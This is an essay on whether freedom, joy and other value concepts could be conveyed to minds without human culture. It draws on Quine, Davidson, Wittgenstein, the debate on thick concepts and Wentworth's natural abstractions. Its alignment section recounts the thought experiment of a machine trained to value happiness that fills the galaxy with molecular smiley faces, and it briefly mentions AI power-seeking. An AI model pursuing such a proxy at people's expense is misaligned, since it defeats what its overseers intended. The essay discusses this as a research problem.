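# Can value concepts like freedom and joy be conveyed to minds without human culture?

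## What it would take to convey a value concept

A value concept, such as freedom, joy or fairness, is one that people use to say what is worth having, doing or being. Some value concepts may rest on things all humans share, or even on features of the world that any intelligent being would notice, while others clearly depend on the history of one people. Philosophers and linguists have long argued over which are which. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the problem more recently because they build systems that never had a human childhood. One way to approach it is to imagine explaining freedom and joy to a mind that has never lived among humans.

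A teacher might introduce "freedom" by showing a caged bird, and then the same bird after someone opens the door. The learner could conclude that freedom means being able to move without obstruction. But that doesn't explain why a citizen who may travel anywhere but may not criticise the government is unfree. To explain that case, the teacher has to describe governments and laws, and why anyone would want to criticise them. "Joy" needs much less of this background, but nobody can point at it. The teacher can show people laughing, or a father meeting his daughter off a train, and a learner that has never felt anything pleasant will see only faces and movements. Understanding freedom seems to require knowledge of human society, while understanding joy seems to require an experience, so success with one would not guarantee success with the other.

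A *parochial concept* is one whose content depends on the history and practices of one culture or group of cultures. For example, nobody could work out the rules of chivalry without knowing something about the knights and courts of medieval Europe. The *culture-independent core* of a concept is the part of its meaning that occurs in every human culture, or that a mind could reach without belonging to any of them. A single word can cover both, as "freedom" does when it refers to unblocked movement, which may be part of the core, and to freedom of the press, which makes sense only to people who have a press.

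### Four questions

Asking whether a concept "can be conveyed" runs together four questions that can have different answers.

An anthropologist might ask whether people in every culture can say that someone feels joy. Even a firm yes would not show whether nonhuman minds have the concept, because humans are so alike to begin with. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this likeness with the political thinker Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who had very different characters but whose brains, laid side by side, would look nearly identical.

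An outsider might form a simple version of some value concepts unaided. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argued that intelligent aliens would arrive at some of our ideas because those ideas are much simpler than anything else that does the same job. He and his student Daniel Bobrow had examined the first few thousand Turing machines, which are idealised computers defined by short lists of rules. Most of them stopped, erased their data or got stuck in loops, and the few that did anything interesting all did a kind of counting. Minsky concluded that any mind that searches through simple processes will find arithmetic long before it finds a close variant of arithmetic, and he suspected that the same is true of the ideas of objects, causes and goals. A creature with goals will meet obstacles, so on this reasoning an alien might well form a bare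 notion of being unhindered. That notion would fall far short of civil liberties, and Minsky himself expected the argument to fail for complicated ideas, which can vary in too many ways. The essayist Paul Graham (2022), in *Alien Truth*, expects aliens to share the principle that practice improves performance, but would not bet either way on whether they would understand justice.

An outsider might learn a value concept from words and examples, which is easier than forming it unaided. In a small real case from chess, the outsiders were humans. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had mastered the game by playing against itself without human supervision. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that exemplified those concepts, and all four got better at solving them. A concept had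 passed from the program to people, but both already had the same board, rules and aim of winning. Someone teaching "joy" to a mind without human culture cannot count on sharing that much with the learner.

An outsider might learn a value concept without being moved by it. A historian can learn exactly which insults obliged a gentleman to fight a duel, and feel no inclination to fight one. More generally, the entry *alien values* on LessWrong, a discussion site much read by AI researchers, holds that no rule requires a mind to value life, liberty or the pursuit of happiness. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that knowledge and values are harder to separate than this. He claims that a mind with no values could not tell which of countless facts and possible actions were relevant, so it could not get anything done, and that language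 models pick up human values along with everything else they learn from human text. His argument gives good reason to think that an intelligent being must have some values, but much less reason to think that one without access to human text would have ours.

### Words, concepts and rankings

People can have a concept without having a word for it. German has a single word, *übermorgen*, for the day after tomorrow, while English speakers have the same concept but use four words to express it. A learner can also use a word without having the concept. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. It also describes young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of juice into a short wide glass and a tall thin one, and believe the tall glass holds more.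 A child and an adult may both want to divide the juice fairly and still disagree, because the child lacks the concept of volume needed to work out what is fair.

*BACH-V* (2026), a study of how language models handle human values, separates two abilities that might count as having a value concept. The first is relating an abstract concept to other abstract concepts, as when a learner reports that freedom is the opposite of slavery. The second is connecting it to concrete instances, such as deciding whether a conscript or a monk under a vow of obedience is free. A learner with a good dictionary might manage the first and fail at the second.

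A *translation equivalent* is the word a dictionary gives for a word in another language, whether or not their meanings match exactly. French *liberté* is the translation equivalent of both "freedom" and "liberty", although English speakers do not always use those two words interchangeably. Finding an equivalent for "freedom" in every dictionary would therefore not show that every language has the same concept.

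People can also share a value concept but rank the value differently. Two neighbours can agree on what freedom is and that a curfew reduces it, but disagree about whether the extra safety is worth the loss. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, measured how much such priorities differ. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and used language models to write possible responses, each expressing one of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. These include self-direction, which is close to freedom, and hedonism, which overlaps with joy. Two experts asked to pick the response that expressed a named value were right 91.3% of the time on average, so the values were recognisable. When 47 people born and living in the United States chose among the responses and filled in a values questionnaire, the correlations between one person's priorities and another's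 ranged from 0.98 to −0.79, which is close to a reversed order. These participants did not take the recognition test, so the study does not prove that they all understood the ten values alike. Still, if priorities differ this much within one country, a difference in priorities between two countries is weak evidence that one of them lacks a concept.

Even one person's ranking is hard to determine. The priorities participants stated on the questionnaire correlated at only 0.41 with those shown by their choices.

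### Kinds of mind

Minds without human culture could be very different from one another. An alien, for example, would have evolved, and would presumably have needs and perhaps a society, but it would share none of our ancestry. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an essay on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why the lack of shared ancestry might matter. Humans understand one another partly by using their own brains as a template. We wince when someone drops a rock on their toe because we simulate the event in ourselves. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that general kindness grew out of this shortcut and out of tribal alliances, and that aliens who formed alliances by calculating degrees of kinship might never develop it. This is a conjecture about evolution based on one planet. It also concerns what aliens would care about rather than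 what they could understand, since an alien could study human kindness successfully without ever feeling any.

Infants and animals are less extreme outsiders. They lack language, and infants have not yet absorbed a culture, but their bodies and nervous systems are much like those of adult humans. Heylighen traces all value to the difference between what helps an organism stay alive and what threatens it. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is already telling good from bad by taste, which is faster and safer than leaving natural selection to weed out animals that eat harmful food. If this is right, something like the pleasant side of joy is far older than any culture. However, a creature can have a preference without having a concept of it. A dog that strains at the lead wants to get loose, but it may have no thought about freedom.

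Some artificial systems learn without human examples, as AlphaZero did, and they may not remain confined to games. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded by the former Google DeepMind researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In this method, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that its trainers set. A general-purpose system that learned only in this way, and never read a human text, would be the nearest thing to an alien that anyone could test. Its trainers would still influence it through their choice of reward and surroundings.

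A language model, like AlphaZero, has no body and no upbringing. But its developers train it on an enormous written record of human culture, in which people have explained, praised and argued about freedom for centuries. When the model explains freedom well, it may be drawing on those explanations. Its success alone cannot show that the concept is independent of culture, just as a foreigner learning the rules of chivalry from books does not show that chivalry is universal.

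Agreement among models does not solve this problem. Huang and colleagues gave their scenarios to ten language models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones, and the models' priorities were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair. This does not establish that the values are universal, because all ten models had learned from human writing, and Huang and colleagues attribute the convergence to alignment training, the stage at which companies shape how a model responds. A language model's success can show that text is enough to teach a concept to a learner of that kind, without a childhood or a body. That helps answer whether an outsider could learn the concept, but not whether one would have formed it alone.

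### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of it concerns values, but Rane and colleagues argue that concepts have to match first. Their earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), analysed the problem formally for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by watching what they do. A system that ignores differences in concepts makes systematic errors. Suppose a walker cannot tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and so leaves them all alone. An observer that assumes the walker can tell them apart will conclude that the walker dislikes mushrooms.

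A dispute about happiness shows how much harm a badly conveyed value concept could do. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that engineers build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. A contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) explains why nobody would notice the problem in time. Early on, the system makes real people smile and everything seems fine. In ordinary life "happy person" and "smiling face" pick out nearly the same cases, so the training examples do not distinguish between them. The difference appears only when the system becomes powerful enough to produce smiles without people.

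Hibbard and others replied, as Heylighen recounts, that a machine which confuses happiness with smileys hardly deserves to be called intelligent. Present-day language models can easily explain the difference, so the reply was right about understanding, but it does not settle which of the two a system would pursue. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that a model can know what "honesty" means without being motivated by it, though he thinks that learning such concepts early, from human text, makes them more likely to shape its motives. He also doubts that an AI's motives have to match ours perfectly, since one that reliably refuses to seize power could be safe even if its reasons were quite unlike ours. But he grants that the more alien a system's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how they will apply in an unfamiliar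 case.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Emotion researchers rely on two measures, *valence* (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and *arousal* (how much bodily activation goes with it). Joy and contentment both have positive valence, but joy usually has higher arousal. Terror has high arousal and negative valence. A learner could place joy correctly on both scales and still not know what distinguishes it from, say, triumph. Freedom is not a feeling, so these measures apply only to the feelings that go with gaining or losing it.

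Most of the other evidence concerns human languages. Some linguists define value words using only semantic primes, a small set of simple meanings that they claim every language can express. A good definition would show that a concept can be stated without culture-bound vocabulary, but a mind that did not already grasp GOOD or FEEL would learn nothing from it. Colexification, the use of one word for two or more concepts, shows which emotions speakers group together. Where unrelated languages group them alike, human biology is a possible cause. A missing word shows only that speakers lack a convenient label, and they may still have the concept. Experiments and surveys can go beyond vocabulary and measure what people notice and prefer, though a survey in several languages depends on accurate translation.

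None of the work discussed here tests a non-human mind. Philosophical arguments about thick concepts, such as cruelty, which both describe and evaluate, can show whether a person who did not share a community's outlook could follow its use of such words. Researchers can compare artificial learners to look for natural abstractions, which are summaries of the world that very different learners would reach because of how the world is. But learners that share data or design may agree for that reason alone. Blind people's knowledge of colour and the performance of language models both show how much a learner can get from words without the matching experience, though those words came from people who had had the experience.

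## Philosophical arguments about outsiders and value words

Philosophers have often studied the outsider's problem by imagining a translator who has no dictionary or interpreter for an unknown language and must work out what its words mean by watching what its speakers do. W. V. Quine called this radical translation, and argued in 1960 that two translators could both do it perfectly and still disagree.

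### What watching people can settle

In Quine's example, a rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. To test the guess, the translator has to ask "Gavagai?" in other situations and see whether speakers agree. That requires knowing the local words for yes and no, which the translator can guess by repeating speakers' own remarks back to them and noting the usual response. After enough trials, the translator may find that speakers agree to "Gavagai?" in just the situations where an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?".

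Quine accepted this much as ordinary, fallible science. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and "gavagai" might refer to any of these. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage. The translator could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after deciding which local expression means "is the same as". If the translator takes that expression to mean "is a stage of the same animal as", the speaker's answers will fit "rabbit stage" just as well as "rabbit". With enough adjustments of this kind, two translators could write manuals that contradict each other but both fit everything the speakers say or would say. This is the *indeterminacy of translation*. Quine thought there was no further fact that would make one of the manuals the correct one.

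A value word raises a similar problem. Local people might say "talu" of a bird that has left its cage, a wild goat on a hill and a traveller alone on a road. The word might mean "free", but "unowned" and "unwatched" fit too. Other cases distinguish these meanings. A prisoner alone in a locked cell is unwatched but not free, and a farmer's dog running loose is unrestrained but has an owner. The translator can ask "Talu?" in each case, so this is ordinary doubt, which more evidence reduces.

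That evidence may be difficult to collect, though. Whether a speaker agrees to "Rabbit?" depends mostly on what is in view. Quine contrasted this with "Bachelor?", where the answer depends on what the speaker knows about the man. "Free?" is usually like "Bachelor?" when asked about a person. An observer who sees two men walking down a road cannot see that one of them will be flogged if he is not back by dark. Quine's remedy was for the translator to settle among the speakers and learn the language as an infant would. An anthropologist can do that, but a mind without a body could not take part in the same way, because it could not be locked up or released.

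Some rival translations would survive even this, but many are harmless. "Talu" might mean that a woman is unhindered, or that her surroundings contain nothing that hinders her. No behaviour could distinguish the two, but the difference wouldn't matter to someone asking whether these people had a word for freedom. Quine also made the stronger claim that rival translations of sentences remote from observation need not be even roughly alike. His example was "Neutrinos lack mass", and "A talu life is better than a safe one" seems nearly as remote. However, he never produced two such translation manuals for a real language, and explained that this would mean doing all the work of translation again.

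Dolan (1967) objected that the criteria for translation in Quine's *Word and Object* leave out much of the evidence relevant to choosing a translation manual, so they do not show that translation is indeterminate. Linguists also expect, for instance, that a short, common word stands for a whole animal and not for a stage of one. Quine regarded this as a practical habit and not a law about how people speak. If facts about what humans tend to notice count as evidence, the habit is reasonable, and much of the indeterminacy between human languages disappears. But the habit assumes that the speaker is enough like us to have a short word for rabbits. A translator could not assume that about an alien, and an alien learning English would face the same difficulty in reverse.

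### How different a language could be

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Quine's student Donald Davidson argued against the idea that some speakers might have concepts so unlike ours that we could translate nothing they said.

If there were speakers whose language we could not translate, we would need some other reason to call their activity a language. One suggestion is that a language organises the world or experience. Davidson replied that a person can organise a closet only by arranging the things in it. A language that organised experiences such as losing a button or hearing an oboe would have to pick out those same events, and would therefore be much like our own. Another suggestion is that a language fits experience, which he took to mean only that most of what its speakers accept is true. We would then have to imagine sentences that are largely true but untranslatable.

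Davidson relied here on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence, a statement like "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". When the sentence is foreign, the second half has to be a translation of it. Davidson concluded that we do not understand truth independently of translation, so "true but untranslatable" has no definite meaning for us. An intermediary would not help, because if Saturnians whose language we understood seemed to tell us that they were translating Plutonian, we would have to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnians correctly.

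A critic can answer that some creature might have a rich language that we will always take for noise, since what exists need not match what humans can recognise. Even then, nobody could convey freedom or joy to that creature, because teaching requires some communication. If some communication is possible, translation has not failed completely.

Davidson accepted that translation can fail in part, as when one language lacks a word that another has. We can make sense of a local failure because we have translated so much around it. A translator who had mastered the other language's words for walls, wishes, permission and punishment might find that nothing matched "freedom", and could explain in English what was missing. So Davidson's argument does not guarantee that an outsider who can talk to us about rocks and weather has any notion of freedom or joy. He also refused to conclude that all speakers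 share a single scheme of concepts, since he held that this claim makes no sense if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ.

Davidson's account of interpretation makes it hard to count shared concepts. We cannot tell what people mean without knowing something of what they believe, or vice versa. An interpreter therefore has to begin by assuming that speakers are right about most things, which is known as the principle of charity. In Davidson's example, a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". The friend may have mistaken one kind of boat for another, but if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, he more likely uses the word differently.

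The translator might then hear people call a contented slave "talu". They may believe, wrongly, that nothing constrains him, or the word may mean something closer to "untroubled". More examples could make one of these explanations much simpler than the other, but Davidson held that no general principle or evidence can force us to attribute such a difference to people's concepts rather than their beliefs. "They disagree with us about freedom" and "they have a different concept" may sometimes describe the same facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* concludes that Davidson did not escape Quine's indeterminacy, because his method also allows rival interpretations.

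### Knowing the words and following the people

Ludwig Wittgenstein's famous remark "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him" seems pessimistic about understanding between different kinds of minds. Readers often connect it with his phrase "forms of life", which refers roughly to the activities and ways of living in which people use words. Boncompagni notes in *Elucidating Forms of Life* that the phrase occurs only five times in *Philosophical Investigations*, and that interpreters disagree about whether humans have one form of life or many. If all humans share one, only the lion is outside it, but if there are many, a person from another culture may be an outsider too.

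Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, calls the reception of Wittgenstein's remark about the talking lion "incredibly muddled". Some critics complain that Wittgenstein knew nothing about animals, since lions do communicate and patient observers can learn much of what they mean. Philosophers have more often taken him to be making a point about language. Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, discusses several readings. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker take Wittgenstein to mean that a lion's life is too far from ours for any of its noises to count as speech, so the talking lion of a fairy tale is really a human being in the shape of a lion. Hanjo Glock takes him to mean that lions might have a language of growls and roars that we could never learn. If either barrier can exist between minds, we have little chance of teaching "joy" to a very alien one.

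Schroeder rejects both readings. He points out that Wittgenstein would not have called noises a language if we could not learn to understand them, a view close to Davidson's. He also notes that in the manuscripts the remark belongs to a discussion of understanding people. In an earlier draft, Wittgenstein added that the lion's behaviour makes it an enigma to us. After a later version, he described someone who gets angry when we see no reason for it and is unmoved by the things that excite us. In a related remark, a traveller has mastered the language of a strange country but still cannot understand the people, and in a note from 1948 Wittgenstein gave Englishwomen as his own example.

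On this reading, the lion's words would be perfectly clear but would not help us understand him. A male lion that takes over a pride may kill the cubs that another male fathered, and we would find this no less strange if he announced his plan beforehand. Schroeder illustrates the point with a Monty Python sketch in which a bed salesman puts a bag over his head whenever anyone says "mattress". The customers can soon predict this but remain baffled. Schroeder argues that to understand people fully, we must be able to imagine doing as they do, which requires some similarity of taste and moral attitude.

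The manuscripts are good evidence for Schroeder's reading, and if it is right, the lion remark has little bearing on whether an outsider could learn our words. An outsider could predict which events make people shout and embrace, correctly report that they feel joy, and still find all of it as odd as the bag. That might be enough for a teacher who wants only to convey the concept, but not if using a value word correctly depends on being able to make sense of the people who use it.

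### Going on to new cases

In 1981, the philosopher John McDowell used thick concepts, such as cruelty and courage, to argue against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes and not beliefs. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that non-cognitivists claim a thick concept can be separated into a description and an evaluation, which philosophers call disentangling. "Cruel" might describe an act as causing a certain kind of suffering, and also express disapproval. If the two can be separated, an outsider could learn the description alone and sort acts just as the locals do, without disapproving of any of them.

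Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes McDowell's key passage, which begins from a premise that most philosophers accept. Two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some way that a neutral description could capture. Someone with unlimited time could therefore list cruel acts in neutral terms. But the acts on the list might have nothing in common that a neutral description could express. Pulling the wings off a fly looks little like reading a shy pupil's diary aloud in class. A person who had memorised a long list of such acts, without seeing what was cruel about them, would not know whether a new act belonged on it. Philosophers call a value concept *shapeless* if no similarity that we can state in non-evaluative terms unites the things it applies to.

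McDowell also drew on Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a man watches someone write 1, 5, 11, 19 and realises that the next number is 29. Any finite series fits many continuations, and a formula is useless to someone who does not know how to apply it. People who continue a series in the same way do so partly because the same step seems natural to all of them. An outsider without our concerns might see the same examples of cruelty as we do and find it natural to continue differently.

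Väyrynen points out that McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice, by showing that value concepts could be shapeless, and that the literature contains no direct argument that they are. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, adds that the argument assumes too much about what non-cognitivists have to believe. They can say, for example, that working out which acts are cruel takes moral judgement as well as a grasp of the word's meaning. McDowell also wrote about understanding an evaluative term, which requires less than endorsing it. A historian of duelling can imagine a gentleman's concern for his honour without sharing it. So the argument is a problem for outsiders who ignore the point of a value word, but not for those who can imagine it.

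Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave the best-known reply in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They argued against the form of *particularism* according to which no finite set of exceptionless principles connects neutral descriptions with moral verdicts. In their example, we learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. We judge it right when we learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept that a fact may count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another, but they hold that the verdicts still follow a pattern.

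Their reason is that people learn the word "right" from a limited number of cases and then apply it to new ones in ways that most speakers accept. If those cases had nothing in common, this success would be a mystery. There must therefore be a pattern in the descriptions, however complicated, and an outsider could in principle learn it too.

Particularists can answer that the cases do have something in common, but that it is evaluative. The cruel acts are alike in being cruel. Children need only a few examples to learn what the word is for because they already dislike pain and humiliation. Jackson, Pettit and Smith further argue that whether a word applies to a thing depends on its nature. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu finds no compelling reason in their arguments to give up shapelessness. The further argument does seem too weak, since the verdict on every act could depend on the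 act's nature even if the acts formed only McDowell's endless list.

The argument from learning is harder to dismiss. A child has a finite brain, so some finite process must lead from what the child sees and hears to the word "cruel". But the child's own reactions are part of that process. The shortest accurate description of the pattern the child learns might be "acts that would make a creature with this nervous system and this upbringing recoil". Such a pattern would explain how children learn the word, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith require, but a learner that could not work out how humans react would be unable to use it. The disagreement about outsiders is then about whether they could also find the pattern without relying on those reactions, as they could if cruelty were a natural abstraction.

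Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka propose a reductive analysis of thick concepts that falls between these two positions. Davis (2026) discusses it in a thesis on the continuing debate. On their account, calling a distribution "just" means roughly that it is good because of certain features that distributions can have, without specifying which ones. To apply the word, an outsider would need the idea of goodness but not a separate, indefinable idea of justice. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that philosophers who reject all such reductions must accept shapelessness, and particularism along with it.

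The two sides expect different results from a learner trained on thousands of descriptions of acts, each written without praise or blame and labelled "cruel" or "not cruel". If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a capable learner with varied enough examples should come to label new acts much as people do, even acts of an unfamiliar kind. If cruelty is shapeless and the learner has not grasped its point, it should do well on acts that resemble its examples and badly on the rest. More examples would lengthen its list of cases but would not solve this problem. The imaginary machine that learned happiness from smiling faces failed in much the same way.

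In practice, neither success nor failure would settle the question. A successful learner might have worked out the human outlook from the labels, which McDowell could accept, while an unsuccessful one might have been too weak to find the pattern. Language models are an especially unclear case because they learn from enormous numbers of examples of human writing, which is full of praise and blame. A learner also shouldn't be expected to agree perfectly with people, since, as Väyrynen observes, speakers who understand a word can still be wrong about what it applies to.

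### Are freedom and joy thick concepts?

In a passage that Bergqvist quotes, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a thick concept as one that often gives someone a reason to act when it applies. If an order is cruel, for example, that is a reason not to carry it out.

Some uses of "free" fail this test. Nobody has a reason to do anything merely because a wheel turns freely. An outsider could learn this sense from neutral descriptions of objects and obstacles, and it is the sense Minsky's aliens might reach unaided. Political uses pass the test, because if a law makes people less free, that is normally a reason against it, even if there are better reasons for it.

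Evaluation also seems to affect which obstacles count as restrictions on freedom. A mountain and a border guard may both keep a villager in her valley, but most people would say that only the guard makes her unfree. Poverty is a harder case, because two people can agree on every fact about the villager's income and the price of a bus ticket and still disagree about whether poverty restricts her freedom. Their disagreement seems to depend partly on whether they think anyone owes her the fare. A learner that took freedom to be the absence of obstacles could not understand their disagreement. McDowell's worry therefore applies much more to political freedom than to free movement.

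Joy gives people reasons too. A father may stay at the beach for another hour because his daughter is happy there. But we seem able to recognise joy without judging whether it is good. A man who rejoices at a rival's ruin feels joy, even if we disapprove. Joy is like pain in this way, and Väyrynen uses pain to argue that shapelessness may have nothing special to do with value. The physical states that count as pain in different creatures may have nothing in common except the role they play in each creature's life. This does not make "pain" an evaluative word, and we can still explain it in psychological terms.

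An outsider might learn about joy from what causes it and what people do when they feel it. It would have to know what people care about, but it would not have to approve of the things they enjoy. Whether it would then have the whole concept depends on whether there is more to a feeling than its causes and effects. If there is, an outsider that had never felt anything could share all our moral opinions and still lack part of what we mean by joy.

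## Would different learners form the same concepts?

If cruelty or freedom were a natural abstraction, an outsider could find it by studying the world, without using human reactions as a guide. The idea comes from John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on AI alignment. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on it. Wentworth has given the idea a mathematical form, so we can ask fairly exactly what a concept would need to carry over from one mind to another.

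### Wentworth's hypothesis

A full water bottle contains more than a million billion billion molecules, yet six numbers are enough to describe where it is and which way it points. Wentworth uses this example in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that our world allows many compact summaries like this, which let us make good predictions while ignoring almost everything else. Under the hypothesis, very different minds will also settle on roughly the same summaries, and these are mostly the ones humans have words for.

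Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. For example, there might be an excellent way to summarise the weather that no human has thought of, or one that only humans would find useful.

Wentworth expects compact summaries to exist because things directly affect only their neighbours. Information about an event has to pass from one place to the next, and noise destroys most of it on the way. According to the telephone theorem, only information that survives every step almost perfectly can matter far away. For example, a person across the room can see where a bottle stands but can't tell how the molecules in it are moving.

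Wentworth infers that humans rely on such summaries from how quickly babies learn words. For pictures that contain a million bits, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting apples from everything else. A learner with no idea which rules were likely would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures to find the right one, but a baby needs one or two. Babies must therefore start with a short list of things that a word might mean, and Wentworth thinks natural abstractions supply it. However, the list could also come from the human brain, in which case every human baby would have it but an alien might not.

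### When one learner's concept carries over to another

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from the problem, made famous by Quine, that two people can predict everything equally well and still think in quite different terms. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one of these people can be sure that the other's concepts contain her own.

A *latent* is something a learner uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Suppose a mint makes two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 40%. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it 1,000 times in front of Alice, then another 1,000 times in front of Bob. The latent is which kind of coin was picked.

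Wentworth and Lorell call a latent *natural* if it meets two conditions. *Mediation* means that the parts of the data are independent of each other given the latent. While we don't know which kind of coin it is, a large number of heads in front of Alice is a reason to expect many heads in front of Bob. Once we know that it is a 60% coin, her flips tell us nothing more about his. *Redundancy* means that any one part of the data is enough to recover the latent. Alice will see roughly 600 heads or roughly 400, and would misjudge the coin less than once in a billion tries. Bob sees none of her flips but reaches the same answer. If X₁ and X₂ are the two runs of flips and Λ is the kind of coin, the conditions are:

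P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ) (mediation)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) (redundancy)

Here f₁ and f₂ are rules for working out the kind of coin from a run of flips, such as "more than 500 heads means a 60% coin".

Suppose Bob never thinks about percentages and explains the flips by where the metal is thickest. As long as he and Alice make the same predictions about both runs, and his latent also satisfies mediation, anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out Alice's. The kind of coin shows up in both runs, and Bob's latent accounts for everything the runs have in common, so it must include the kind of coin. It may also include other things, such as the coin's exact shape. If Bob's latent satisfies redundancy as well, then Alice's also determines his, and they have the same concept even though they describe it differently.

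Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob might memorise the first 1,000 flips and use the whole list as his latent. The list trivially satisfies mediation, because once we know the first run, nothing in it is left to predict. To be sure of finding her own latent inside Bob's, Alice needs one that can be worked out from the first run alone. Bob could just as well have memorised the second run, so her latent must also be one that can be worked out from that run alone.

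Real cases meet the conditions only approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the coin's chance of landing heads can be anything from 0 to 1, so 1,000 flips cannot determine it exactly. The more common side will still be the same in both runs, unless the coin is nearly fair, and the theorems allow for small errors of this kind. In physics, for example, we can find the temperature of a whole gas at equilibrium from any sizeable portion of it, and once we know the temperature, the details of one portion don't help us predict those of another.

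The guarantee covers only learners who already make the same predictions and divide the data into the same parts, and an alien with other senses might do neither. Many sets of data also have no natural latent. We therefore have to say what data a value concept summarises before we can apply the test to it.

### What data would reveal freedom or joy?

A goat on a rope is a little like the coin. It wanders all day and stops whenever the rope pulls tight. Anyone who watches on Monday can work out how far the rope reaches, and someone who watches on Tuesday will get the same answer. Once we know the rope's reach, Monday's wanderings don't help us predict Tuesday's, except through what they show about the goat's habits. A mind with no interest in liberty could still find the rope's reach useful, for example when deciding where to plant lettuces.

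But a tethered goat that has given up pulling might never reach the end of its rope, and a prisoner might stop testing the door. Whether they are free depends on what would happen if they tried to leave, and an observer cannot learn that from their behaviour if they never try.

Political freedom fits the conditions less easily. The parts of the data might be a country's newspapers, courts, border posts and conversations in bars. In a brutal dictatorship, any one of these could reveal what kind of regime it was. But in many countries people can travel freely and cannot criticise the government, so an observer at the airport and an observer in a newsroom would reach opposite conclusions about whether the country was free. They might do better with several summaries, such as freedom of movement and freedom of the press, and "freedom" would then be a human label for these. More data would also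 not settle the dispute over whether poverty makes a villager unfree.

Joy seems a better candidate. A person's face, voice and choices tend to change together, and a hidden state that affects all of them would explain why. But any one sign is weak evidence by itself, because people smile out of politeness and a racing heart can mean terror. Someone hiding her joy also controls her face and voice together, so the two would remain linked even after we knew how she felt. Mediation would then fail unless the summary also included her wish to hide it.

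An alien with enough recordings of people might infer valence and arousal more easily than the difference between joy and triumph, because valence and arousal affect nearly everything people do.

### Unaided, or by studying humans

People who say that human values are a natural abstraction can mean two different things. They can mean that many minds would form these concepts without ever meeting us, just as any civilisation that does geometry will have the concept of a circle. Or they can mean that any mind that studied us closely would come to represent our values. No alien would happen to think of the outline of Norway, for example, but one that mapped the Earth would soon have a concept of it.

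*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a game played on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares, whose colours the player can change. One program earns points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another earns points for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. Both have too little memory to store an instruction for every square. The essay predicts that the first program will form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and that the second won't because they are no use to it.

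A program that plays alone has no need to represent another program's goal. A reader replied that this changes if both programs play on the same board, because each then has to learn the concepts that define the other's goal in order to predict its next move.

If human values are like the circle, aliens would have something close to our idea of freedom before they met us. So would a capable program that learned entirely by trial and error, without any human text. Freedom would then have a culture-independent core in the strongest sense, and a teacher would only have to tell the learner which of its existing concepts the word "freedom" refers to.

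If value concepts are like the concept of Norway, we can conclude much less. A capable system that learns about people should still form some representation of what they value. Researchers could look for that representation, and people could talk to the system about values and expect it to understand. But this would tell us nothing about minds that have never studied us. It would not even show that all humans share the values, because any mind that studied medieval Europe closely enough would also represent the rules of chivalry.

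Such a mind would also need a reason to study us. People learned what honeybees' dances mean, as *Abstractions are not Natural* points out, but only after years of work by researchers who wanted to know. An observer might also find several equally good summaries of what humans value, because humans disagree with one another and one person's choices often conflict.

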